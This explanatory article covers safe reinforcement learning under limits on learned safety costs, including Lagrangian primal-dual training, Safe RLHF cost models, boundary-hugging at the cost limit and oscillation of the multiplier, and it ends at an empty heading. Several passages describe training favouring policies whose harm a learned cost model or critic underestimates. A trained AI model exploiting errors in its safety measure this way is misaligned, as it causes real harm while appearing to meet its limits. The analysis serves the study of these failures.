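# Boundary-hugging and oscillation when policies are optimized against learned safety costs

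## Training under a limit on a learned safety cost

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the outcome, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number that measures harm, and limits how much harm the system may cause on average. Often nobody can measure the harm directly, or far enough ahead, so a neural network estimates it. Training therefore applies the limit to estimated harm, which can differ from actual harm. This method is used in robotics and in the fine-tuning of language models.

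*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019) introduced a task that illustrates most parts of this setup. A small simulated robot, which can turn and drive forwards or backwards, has to reach a goal circle on a flat floor. When it arrives, the goal moves somewhere else. The floor also has hazards, which are circles the robot can drive through. Each time step inside a hazard adds 1 to a count. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit is an average count of 25 per episode, or 2.5% of the robot's time. The layout changes at random with every episode, so the robot can't memorize a route. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a robot trained without a limit on its version of this task spent about 48 steps per episode in hazards, 1.93 times the permitted count.

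The *policy* is the rule that turns the robot's sensor readings (the *state*) into an action, and here it is a neural network. The *reward* is the number to maximize, here a bonus for moving towards the goal and another for reaching it. The *cost* measures harm, and here it is 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Because layouts and actions are partly random, training aims to maximize the *expected return*, which is the average over many episodes. The *cost limit*, written $d$, is the largest average cost that the training problem permits.

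### From a limit to a price

The standard way to write this down is the constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes that the policy generates. The discount factor $\gamma$, typically 0.99, gives later steps less weight. Ray and colleagues omit it and sum over the 1,000 steps. The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it even if some episodes go far over.

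Ray and colleagues give two reasons for limiting the total cost instead of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to a limit of 25. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, unlike a fixed penalty, a limit reflects how safety requirements usually saturate: once a system is safe enough, lowering the cost further brings no useful benefit.

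To solve the constrained problem, most methods turn the limit back into a penalty, but an adjustable one. They form the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and look for $\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\pi} L(\pi, \lambda)$. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a price per unit of cost. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a step through a hazard pays off only if it brings more than half a unit of extra reward. The outer minimization gives the direction in which the price should move. While the cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$; while the cost is under the limit, lowering $\lambda$ does. So the price rises during violations and falls otherwise.

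In theory there is a penalty weight $\lambda^*$ at which the penalized problem and the constrained one have the same solution. Finding it by hand takes many training runs. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight simulated tasks, with ten repetitions of each. The right weight differed a lot between tasks and also depended on the cost limit, so practitioners usually adjust the weight automatically during training.

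### One round of primal-dual training

The adjusting loop has the name primal-dual training, after the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable). One round, in its simplest form, goes like this:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens. Spoor and colleagues collect 20,000 steps per round, which is twenty episodes of the goal task.
2. Average the total cost of those episodes. Call the result $\hat{J}_C$.
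3. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The maximum with zero is there because a negative price would reward harm.
4. Improve the policy a little, treating reward minus $\lambda$ times cost as the thing to maximize. Then go back to step 1.

Spoor and colleagues start $\lambda$ at 1.0 with a step size of 0.035. Suppose the limit is 25 and the first batch has an average cost of 45. The update raises $\lambda$ to $1.0 + 0.035 \times 20 = 1.7$. If a later batch averages 15, $\lambda$ drops by 0.35, to 1.35. Their implementation rescales the reward and cost gradients to equal length, then weights the reward by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The two therefore have equal weight at $\lambda = 1$, and the cost has 63% of the weight at $\lambda = 1.7$. A full run of 35 million steps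 repeats this process 1,750 times.

The convergence theory assumes that the policy has nearly finished adapting to the current penalty weight before the weight changes again. Step 4 improves the policy only a little between changes, which is part of the reason the safety cost and the weight can oscillate.

### Three things that "learned cost" can mean

In the goal task the simulator reports every unsafe step exactly. Even so, training needs a learned quantity, because an action taken now may lead into a hazard twenty steps later. A *cost critic* is a network that predicts the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Its usual training target is the cost just observed plus the discounted value of its own prediction for the next step:

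$$Q_C(s,a) \;\approx\; c(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_C(s', a').$$

The facts about harm are right in this case, and only the forecast can be wrong.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, contrast the cost critic with the reward critic. Reward predictions can be far off and still be useful if they rank actions correctly, but cost predictions are compared with a numerical limit, so even a small error can cause trouble. If the true cost is 24, the limit is 25 and the prediction is 26, an update that relies on the prediction raises the penalty on cost when it should lower it.

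A *cost model* is a network trained on human labels or comparisons to score how harmful a single action or response is. Language models need one because no simulator counts harmful sentences. The score is only an estimate of harm, and nothing in the training loop corrects it. Ray and colleagues anticipated the need for learned costs. Critics of the constrained approach had argued that a badly designed cost function just moves the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues replied that the techniques for learning rewards from human data also work for costs. They do, but a learned cost has the same weaknesses as a learned reward.

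The last option is to predict the cost inside a *world model*, a learned simulator that forecasts what the environment will do next. *SafeDreamer* (2023) trains its policy on imagined 15-step sequences, each starting from a recorded observation and continuing with predicted ones. Errors can therefore come from the predicted observations as well as from the predicted cost.

These kinds can be combined. In language-model fine-tuning, a cost model typically scores the finished response and a critic predicts that score from the unfinished text, so the critic's predictions contain the cost model's errors as well as its own.

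### Training a cost model from comparisons and labels

The usual method comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a seven-billion-parameter language model under a cost limit. Paid annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response is safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation or self-harm. The annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the more harmful one, separately from judging which is more helpful.

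The cost model $C(y,x)$ reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number. Let $y_w$ be the response that the annotator found more harmful and $y_l$ the other, and let $s = +1$ for an unsafe response and $s = -1$ for a safe one. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss to minimize is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(y_w,x) - C(y_l,x)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w,x)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l,x)\big)\big].$$

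The first term is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these differences unchanged, so this term trains the network to rank responses but can't set the boundary between safe and unsafe. The two label terms set that boundary at zero by pushing the scores of unsafe responses above it and those of safe responses below it.

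If an unsafe response scores 2 and a safe one scores −1, the comparison term contributes 0.05 and the label terms contribute 0.44. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the comparison term at 0.05 but raises the label terms to 2.13, because the safe response now has a positive score. Dai and colleagues describe the zero point as an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with the label terms comparing every real response to it.

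A cost limit has meaning only because of that zero point. Ideally, every response would satisfy $C(y,x) \le 0$. Dai and colleagues consider this too hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, so they limit the average score instead, to at most 0 in the first round of training and at most −3 in the next two. They update the multiplier with a variant of the basic rule that adjusts $\ln \lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive without clipping, and they use a moving average of the cost model's scores. The cost model correctly classified 96% of held-out examples as safe or unsafe in the first round and about 85% in the later rounds, for which they had added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

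A policy's average cost can be within the limit even when many of its responses score as unsafe. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained their cost model with the same loss and selected a language model whose average cost was −0.58, just below the limit of 0. The standard deviation was 16.7, so a large share of individual responses presumably scored as unsafe.

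### The usual algorithms and test tasks

Two algorithms recur throughout the experiments. PPO-Lagrangian combines the multiplier with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that keeps each policy update small. PPO is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from data that the current policy has just collected. SAC-Lagrangian combines the multiplier with soft actor-critic (SAC), which is *off-policy*, meaning it learns from a replay buffer of past experience, including experience from much older versions of the policy. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) credits PPO-Lagrangian to Ray and colleagues and SAC-Lagrangian to a 2020 paper by Ha and colleagues.

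Off-policy learning needs far less interaction with the environment, which matters when each interaction can do damage, but it relies more heavily on the critic. PPO-Lagrangian can compute $\hat{J}_C$ directly from the episodes it has just run. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes an off-policy version in which the multiplier update replaces the measured cost with the critic's prediction, averaged over states from the replay buffer. The critic's errors therefore affect the multiplier as well as the policy.

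Most of the evidence comes from simulated tasks. Safety Gym, the suite that contains the goal task, has 18 environments with constraints. They combine three robots (the simple one above, a wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo") with three jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) at two densities of obstacles. Besides hazards, the environments contain fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Averaged over all 18, PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of plain PPO's return, and its excess over the cost limit was 2.6% of plain PPO's. Some of that return was lost to meeting the safety constraint, but some was lost because PPO-Lagrangian failed to learn the task with the four-legged robot, where it earned essentially nothing.

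Safety-Gymnasium is the successor to Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the tasks after support ended for the software that Safety Gym ran on. They also added more robots and a set of velocity tasks, in which a simulated animal or humanoid runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. On the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost by 98% and the reward by 45%.

Three effects recur when a policy trains against a limit in this way. One is boundary-hugging, where the policy's cost ends up at or very near the limit. In Spoor and colleagues' runs on the goal task, PPO-Lagrangian finished at an average cost of 25.5 under a limit of 25. Under a limit of 10, it finished at 9.1, and its return fell from 22.8 to 6.6.

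Training can also oscillate, with the cost repeatedly rising above the limit and falling back. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) regard this as inherent in the basic multiplier update. They show a run with a four-legged robot in which the cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training.

The last is the exploitation of errors, where training favours policies whose cost the network happens to underestimate. Wu and colleagues compared SAC-Lagrangian's predictions during training with the average discounted cost over 100 episodes of the current policy. On both of their example tasks, the critic's estimates were far too low and the policy did a poor job of staying within the limit.

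## Why the best permitted policy sits at the cost limit

Boundary-hugging is usually the correct solution to the constrained problem. If more cost would bring more reward, a policy that stays well under the limit gives up reward the limit allows. A problem with one variable is enough to show this.

### A robot that only chooses its speed

Suppose a delivery robot drives at a constant speed $x$. Its reward is $10x - x^2$, which rises until $x = 5$ and then falls. Its cost is $x$, and the cost limit is 3.

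Without the limit, the best speed would be 5, where the reward's slope $10 - 2x$ reaches zero and the reward is 25. The limit rules out every speed above 3. Below 5, each increase in speed raises the reward, so the best permitted speed is 3, with a reward of 21. Driving at 2.9 is permitted too, but gives a reward of only 20.59.

Primal-dual training reaches the same answer through the Lagrangian, which here is

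$$L(x, \lambda) = 10x - x^2 - \lambda\,(x - 3).$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ of at most 10, the speed that maximizes $L$ is $x = (10 - \lambda)/2$. A few values show how the multiplier moves:

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Best speed, which is also the cost | Reward | Next change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | up |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | up |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | none |
| 6 | 2 | 16 | down |

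The only resting point is $\lambda = 4$, where the cost equals the limit. Substituting the best speed back into $L$ gives $25 - 2\lambda + \lambda^2/4$, which is also smallest at $\lambda = 4$, where it equals 21. So the minimum of the penalized problem equals the best permitted reward.

In many optimization problems the two numbers differ by an amount called the duality gap, and then no multiplier recovers the constrained solution. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. Their proof covers unrestricted policies. With neural network policies a small gap can remain, and it shrinks as the network gets better at approximating arbitrary policies.

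Raising the limit to 6 leaves the best speed at 5, because going faster lowers the reward. The penalized expression becomes $25 + \lambda + \lambda^2/4$, which is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, so the multiplier drops to zero and one unit of permitted cost goes unused. Boundary-hugging therefore depends on the limit ruling out a policy with higher reward.

### Complementary slackness

The two versions of the example illustrate a general rule called *complementary slackness*. At the solution,

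$$\lambda^* \big(J_C(\pi^*) - d\big) = 0,$$

so either the multiplier is zero or the cost equals the limit. (Both can hold at once, as they do in the example with a limit of exactly 5.)

The rule follows from the minimization over $\lambda$. If the cost is under the limit, lowering $\lambda$ lowers the Lagrangian, so the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$. If the cost is over the limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers the Lagrangian without bound, so there is no minimum. So $\lambda$ can be positive at a solution only if the cost equals the limit.

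Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state the condition without multipliers in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It applies to problems with finitely many states and actions in which at least one policy satisfies the cost limit $d$. If every policy that maximizes the reward ignoring the limit would violate it, then every best permitted policy has a cost of exactly $d$.

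Their proof works by mixing policies. Under the limit of 3, a speed of 2 earns a reward of 16 at a cost of 2. If the robot instead drives at 5 in one episode out of three and at 2 in the others, the average cost rises to 3, which is still permitted, and the average reward rises to 19. So a speed of 2 can't be the best permitted policy. The same argument rules out any policy that leaves part of the limit unused, because mixing in a small enough share of the unconstrained policy always keeps the average cost within the limit. In the general case, Fan and colleagues mix how often each policy takes each action in each state. Average reward and average cost are both linear in these frequencies, and some single policy always produces the mixture.

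This result describes the best policy, which training may not find. Fan and colleagues say it carries over to neural networks only if the network can represent a policy as good as the best one. Even then, gradient training can get stuck at a worse policy, and they write that standard methods often settle below the limit. They treat this as a defect and calculate the reward it loses. If the policy changes that raise reward and cost partly overlap, a policy under the limit can gain reward by using some of the unused cost. For example, at a speed of 2 the reward slope is 6, so using half of the one unused unit of cost should raise the reward by about 3. The exact gain is 2.75, from 16 to 18.75.

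Their own algorithm makes the trade by design, with boundary-hugging as the goal. One part of each update raises the reward while leaving the cost unchanged to first order. The other part moves the cost towards the limit, so it increases the cost whenever the policy is under the limit. On a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, they report that the algorithm achieved more reward and a cost closer to the limit than the methods they compared it with.

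### The multiplier as a slope

The multiplier also measures how much reward the limit is costing. Let $V(d)$ be the best achievable reward when the permitted cost is $d$. For the robot,

$$V(d) = 10d - d^2 \ \text{ for } 0 \le d \le 5, \qquad V(d) = 25 \ \text{ for } d > 5.$$

The slope of the first piece is $10 - 2d$. At $d = 3$ the slope is 4, the same as the multiplier. At $d = 6$ the curve is flat and the multiplier is 0. Loosening the limit from 3 to 3.1 raises the best reward from 21 to 21.39. This increase of 0.39 is close to the $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$ we would expect from the multiplier.

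The match holds in general, and the argument is short. With a zero duality gap, no policy can push the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ above $V(d)$. Rearranging, any policy with a cost of at most $d'$ satisfies

$$J_R(\pi) \;\le\; V(d) + \lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big) \;\le\; V(d) + \lambda^*(d' - d).$$

So $V(d')$ never rises above a straight line of slope $\lambda^*$ that touches the curve at $d$. If the curve has a well-defined slope at $d$, that slope is $\lambda^*$.

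Paternain and colleagues also prove that $V$ is concave, again by mixing policies. A mixture of the best policies for two limits satisfies the average of those limits and earns the average of their rewards. Each further unit of permitted cost therefore raises the best reward by at most as much as the one before. The multiplier is high when the limit is tight and falls as the limit loosens.

### What the frontiers look like in practice

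Spoor and colleagues measured this curve on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in a study from October 2025 (revised March 2026). Four are navigation tasks, in which the simple robot drives in circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, simulated bodies called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run under a speed limit. For each of the 25 fixed multipliers, they averaged the policy's return and cost over the last 5% of training. Plotting average return against average cost gives an empirical *return-cost frontier*, an estimate of $V(d)$.

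They then trained policies at two cost limits per task with three ways of setting the multiplier: the best fixed value according to the frontier, the plain gradient update, and a PID update, which adds damping. With ten random seeds per configuration, there were $8 \times (25 + 3 \times 2) \times 10 = 2{,}480$ training runs in total, which took about 57,000 processor-core hours.

The frontiers have different shapes. On the circle task, the return climbs steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and barely rises after that. On the button task, the slope is roughly the same everywhere. Hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again. The second steep stretch is odd because a concave curve can't become steeper as the limit loosens. If Hopper's best policies had those returns, a mixture of a slow policy and a very fast one would outperform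 every policy in between. Probably training didn't find the best policies in the middle of the range, or the averaging distorted the curve. Spoor and colleagues suspect that smoothing across widely scattered runs caused a related irregularity on this task.

As the theory predicts, the best fixed multiplier was higher under the tighter cost limit on all eight tasks. On the goal task, it was 2.31 for a limit of 25 and 4.67 for a limit of 10. On the button task, it rose from 4.33 to 7.95. The running tasks used limits of 400 and 25, and Hopper's multiplier rose from 0.07 to 1.11. However, these values aren't slopes of return per unit of cost, because the implementation rescales the gradients.

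The plain gradient update mostly brought the cost close to the limit when the limit was tight. The goal task finished within one unit of both its limits, 25 and 10. The running tasks came out as follows, with the spread after the ± sign:

| Task | Cost, limit 25 | Return, limit 25 | Cost, limit 400 | Return, limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 24.5 ± 6.2 | 1,683 | 357.8 ± 35.0 | 1,683 |
| Walker2d | 22.6 ± 5.6 | 3,128 | 381.7 ± 59.0 | 3,400 |
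| HalfCheetah | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 2,746 | 315.4 ± 190.7 | 2,940 |
| Ant | 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,387 | 323.5 ± 162.7 | 2,727 |

With a limit of 25, all four ended within 3 units of it. With a limit of 400, all four ended below it, Walker2d by 18 and HalfCheetah by 85. The spread for HalfCheetah and Ant is so wide that "near the limit" doesn't fairly describe individual runs.

The returns are more surprising than the costs, because raising the cost limit from 25 to 400 didn't increase them. The Hopper policies used most of the higher limit but earned the same return, and the Ant policies earned less. The Ant policies trained under the limit of 25 would also have satisfied the limit of 400, so the ones trained under the looser limit were clearly not the best permitted. The theorem therefore can't fully explain where these runs ended.

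The multiplier's update rule also pulls the average cost up to the limit, whether or not the extra cost brings much reward. Stooke and colleagues point out that the plain update is what engineers call integral control, because the multiplier adds up past violations, counting cost below the limit as a negative violation. While the average cost is under the limit, the multiplier keeps falling, and it can settle only when the cost equals the limit or the multiplier reaches zero.

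Fixed multipliers don't pull the cost toward the limit. The values that Spoor and colleagues chose for a limit of 25 produced average costs of 4.8 on the circle task, 6.3 for Hopper, 3.0 for Walker2d, 4.8 for HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Ant. In most cases, the lower cost wasn't worth the lost return. Ant's return fell to −2,602, with a very large spread. But HalfCheetah earned 2,862 with a fixed multiplier, slightly more than with the plain update, at about a fifth of the cost. The difference in return is well within the spread, so the safest reading is that HalfCheetah gained nothing from the additional cost.

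Neither automatic update was consistently better across tasks and limits. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each method at several limits, chosen from steep and flat parts of the frontier, such as 15 and 40 on the goal task. Nearly all of their evidence comes from PPO. A smaller trial of SAC on the circle task, with 15 multipliers and five seeds, produced a differently shaped frontier and a worse trade-off.

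There is also evidence that policies don't settle at the limit when training is shorter. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained several standard algorithms for one million steps, against 35 million for Spoor and colleagues, and then ran each final policy for 100 fresh episodes. On the goal task with a limit of 25, the average cost was 48 for SAC-Lagrangian and 55 for PPO-Lagrangian. Other runs ended far below the limit: SAC-Lagrangian averaged 2.9 on Ant and 1.6 on Walker2d. The two studies also measured cost differently, since Tetteh and Fleming removed the randomness from the policy's actions before testing it, but the length of training probably explains most of the gap on the goal task. Policies seem to end up near the limit after long, well-tuned training, and a run that stops early can finish far above or below it.

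### No room for error

A policy at the limit has no slack, so even a small underestimate of its cost leads to a violation. Suppose the delivery robot's true cost is 10% higher than the cost it trained on, either because the measurement was wrong or because the floor has since become more slippery. Under the limit of 3, which is binding, the robot drives at 3 and its true cost is 3.3, which is a violation. Under the limit of 6, which is not binding, it drives at 5 and its true cost is 5.5, which is still within the limit. Training can add to the error by favouring policies whose cost the estimate understates.

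Ordinary variation between training runs has the same effect, because if the average over many runs is at the limit, some runs are normally above it. Spoor and colleagues draw this conclusion from their own table and ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need.

Even a policy whose true average cost equals the limit will exceed it in many single episodes. If episode costs were scattered evenly around the limit, half of the episodes would exceed it. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested PPO-Lagrangian on three tasks adapted from Safety Gym, with ten seeds each. The algorithm kept the average cost around its limit of 15, and about 35% of episodes went over. We would expect a share below one half if a minority of very costly episodes pulled up the average.

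Tetteh and Fleming's results show how unevenly costs can be distributed across episodes. On the goal task they also tested constrained policy optimization (CPO), which builds the limit into each policy update instead of using a multiplier. Its average cost was 19, under the limit of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. That tenth accounts for 13.9 of the 19, so the other nine tenths averaged under 6. The policy was not reliably safe, and its return was also poor, at 2.9 compared with 25.4 for SAC-Lagrangian and 10.2 for PPO-Lagrangian, which both violated the limit.

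A limit on average cost allows a policy to be careful in some situations and reckless in others. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) saw this in *Sauté RL* when they trained a simulated double pendulum to balance, with a cost for tilting into an unsafe range of angles. Policies trained under an average limit favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost met the limit, but the costs of individual episodes varied widely, and some episodes resembled those of a policy trained without a limit.

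Sootla and colleagues also ran a point-robot navigation task in which the average-cost limit of 20 hardly restricted the policy. A policy trained without any constraint already averaged 16.2, and the Lagrangian version averaged 19.2. For both, one episode in ten had a cost of at least 52. Limiting the average can't prevent these episodes, because the average was already acceptable. Preventing them requires a constraint on single episodes, which is a different training problem.

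### Is it wrong to use the whole limit?

A natural reply is that a correctly chosen limit already includes the acceptable risk. If a designer decides that 25 unsafe steps per episode are tolerable, a robot that averages 25 is doing what the designer asked, and one that averages 10 is giving up reward for safety that nobody requested. Ray and colleagues argue similarly that safety saturates, so lowering the cost below an adequate limit brings no useful benefit. Jung and colleagues argue for a limit on how often episodes may be too costly. On their simplest task, their algorithm's share of costly episodes almost exactly matched the permitted share, while a more cautious competitor stayed below it and earned less reward.

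The logic is sound, but it relies on demanding assumptions about the cost measure. The measure has to track harm closely, including for the policy that training produces. It also has to combine unsafe steps in a way that reflects the harm they do. An average of hazard steps treats 100 unsafe steps in one episode the same as one unsafe step in each of 100 episodes, which may be reasonable for wear on a robot's wheels but is a poor description of collisions with people. Finally, the conditions of use have to resemble those of training, because a designer who accepts a cost of 25 hasn't accepted whatever cost the same behaviour incurs on a different floor.

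The limit also has to come from a judgement about risk, and in the benchmarks it mostly doesn't. Ji and colleagues list a limit of 25 for all their baseline algorithms. Sootla and colleagues chose the limit for their navigation tasks to match the average cost of a policy trained without one. Spoor and colleagues remark that practitioners often pick an arbitrary number without checking how restrictive it is. An arbitrary limit is fine for comparing algorithms, but it gives no reason to think that the last unit of permitted cost is an acceptable risk.

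The reply is weakest where the frontier is nearly flat. If the delivery robot's cost limit is 4.9, its best permitted speed is 4.9, for a reward of 24.99. Slowing down to 4.5 would cut the cost by 8% and the reward by only 1%. Most people would take that trade if they cared at all about harm below the limit, but such harm has no weight in the constrained problem, so 4.9 remains the unique best answer. Hopper is a more extreme case, where the plain update raised the average cost from 25 to 358 when the limit allowed it, with no gain in reward.

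## Why the multiplier and the cost oscillate

In the speed example, training can settle only at a speed of 3 with a multiplier of 4, and the speed may cross the limit several times first. The multiplier responds to violations that have already happened, so it tends to be too low while the cost is rising and too high by the time the cost has come back down.

### The policy and the multiplier as an oscillator

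Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), worked out the mathematics for neural networks that have to satisfy exact constraints, and Stooke and colleagues apply it to reinforcement learning. Let $x$ stand for the policy's parameters, $f(x)$ for the negative of the reward, and $g(x)$ for the cost minus the limit. If we treat primal-dual training as continuous motion, then

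$$\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha\, g(x).$$

A dot means the rate of change over training time, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier moves. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term acts as the spring and pulls the policy back towards the limit. The friction is $A\dot{x}$, and its strength depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. Platt and Barr show that friction reduces the sum of the kinetic energy and the energy stored in the spring. If $A$ is positive definite, meaning that friction opposes movement in every direction, and the variables stay bounded, the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint.

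For the robot, $f = x^2 - 10x$ and $g = x - 3$, so $A = 2$. Writing $u = x - 3$ for the deviation from the limit, we get

$$\ddot{u} + 2\dot{u} + \alpha u = 0.$$

Substituting $u = e^{st}$ gives $s^2 + 2s + \alpha = 0$, so $s = -1 \pm \sqrt{1-\alpha}$. For $\alpha$ up to 1, both roots are real and the speed settles without oscillating. Above 1, the roots are complex and the speed oscillates around the limit with shrinking swings. One unit of time is how long the policy would take, under a fixed multiplier, to close 86% of the gap between the speed and its best value.

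Take $\alpha = 9$, where $s = -1 \pm 2.83i$, and let the robot start from a standstill with a multiplier of 0. While its speed is below 3, the multiplier stays at 0 and only the reward affects the speed. The speed is still rising at a rate of 4 when it reaches the limit, and from that moment

$$u(t) = \frac{4}{\sqrt{8}}\, e^{-t} \sin(\sqrt{8}\,t).$$

The speed peaks at 3.86, returns to 3 after 1.11 units of time, drops to 2.72, and then overshoots again to 3.09. Other values of $\alpha$ give the following results, with time counted from the first crossing:

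| Multiplier rate $\alpha$ | Highest speed | Highest multiplier | Time until the speed stays within 0.1 of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.86 | 4.00 | 59 |
| 1 | 4.47 | 4.00 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 3.86 | 5.32 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.35 | 6.92 | 1.2 |

The speed overshoots the limit in every row, including the two without oscillation, because the multiplier can't start rising until there is a violation.

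The units of cost also affect oscillation. Platt and Barr point out that multiplying $g$ by a constant doesn't change the solution, but a large enough constant causes oscillation. If the robot's designer counted cost in thirds of a unit, both the violation and the effect of each unit of the multiplier would triple, so a run with $\alpha = 1$ would behave like one with $\alpha = 9$. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* shows the same effect in hardware, where a circuit voltage rings around its target after an increase in the strength of the constraint.

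### A quarter of a cycle behind

Because the plain update adds up past violations (integral control), the multiplier peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. In the run with $\alpha = 9$, the multiplier is 5.32 at that moment. Holding the speed at the limit of 3 takes a multiplier of only 4, so the speed keeps falling. The multiplier then falls while the speed is under 3, reaching 3.57 by the time the speed returns to the limit. This is too low to hold the speed there, so the reward pulls it over the limit again.

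The multiplier therefore peaks roughly a quarter of a cycle after the cost (exactly a quarter if the swings don't shrink). Stooke and colleagues found this 90-degree shift in their run with the four-legged robot and describe it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller. In *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Dai, Ji and colleagues give the same explanation for the oscillation: the policy violates the constraint before the multiplier has taken full effect, and becomes overcautious once the multiplier has grown too large.

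Starting with the right multiplier doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the robot starts from a standstill with a multiplier of 4 and $\alpha = 9$. The multiplier falls while the robot speeds up, because the robot is still under the limit, and reaches 0 when the speed is only about 1.3. After that, the run is the same as if the multiplier had started at 0. Stooke and colleagues note more generally that a multiplier can drift away from a correct starting value because each round only partly optimizes the policy.

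### When nothing damps the swings

All the friction in the speed example comes from the curvature of the reward. If the reward were the straight line $4x$ instead, the multiplier that balances it would still be 4, but $A$ would be 0 and the equation would become $\ddot{u} + \alpha u = 0$. With $\alpha = 9$ and the same start, the speed would swing between 1.67 and 4.33 forever, and the multiplier between 0 and 8.

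Platt and Barr ran into undamped oscillations when they used their method to decode a noisy signal. The objective was linear, and they had to add a quadratic penalty on constraint violations to make the system settle.

Any constrained Markov decision process is linear when described by how often the policy takes each action in each state, so linear rewards are not a special case. Linear problems have no curvature to damp the oscillation, so the damping has to come from something else, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

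Real training also moves in steps. Let $v$ be the multiplier minus 4, and update both variables at the same moment with step size $\eta$. With $\alpha = 1$, the linear example becomes

$$u \leftarrow u - \eta v, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \eta u.$$

This is a bilinear game, in which one side adjusts $u$, the other adjusts $v$, and the objective contains their product. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show that the update matrix for this game has eigenvalues $1 \pm i\eta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the coupling (here 1). Their magnitude is $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2\sigma^2}$, which is above 1 for any step size $\eta$, so the variables spiral away from the solution. With $\eta = 0.1$, they are 64% farther from it after 100 steps than at the start.

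If the two sides take turns instead, each using the other's newest value, the variables in this example circle the solution without spiralling outwards or converging. *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) describes cycling as a recognized behaviour of gradient methods in problems where one side minimizes what the other maximizes.

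### Average and last iterate

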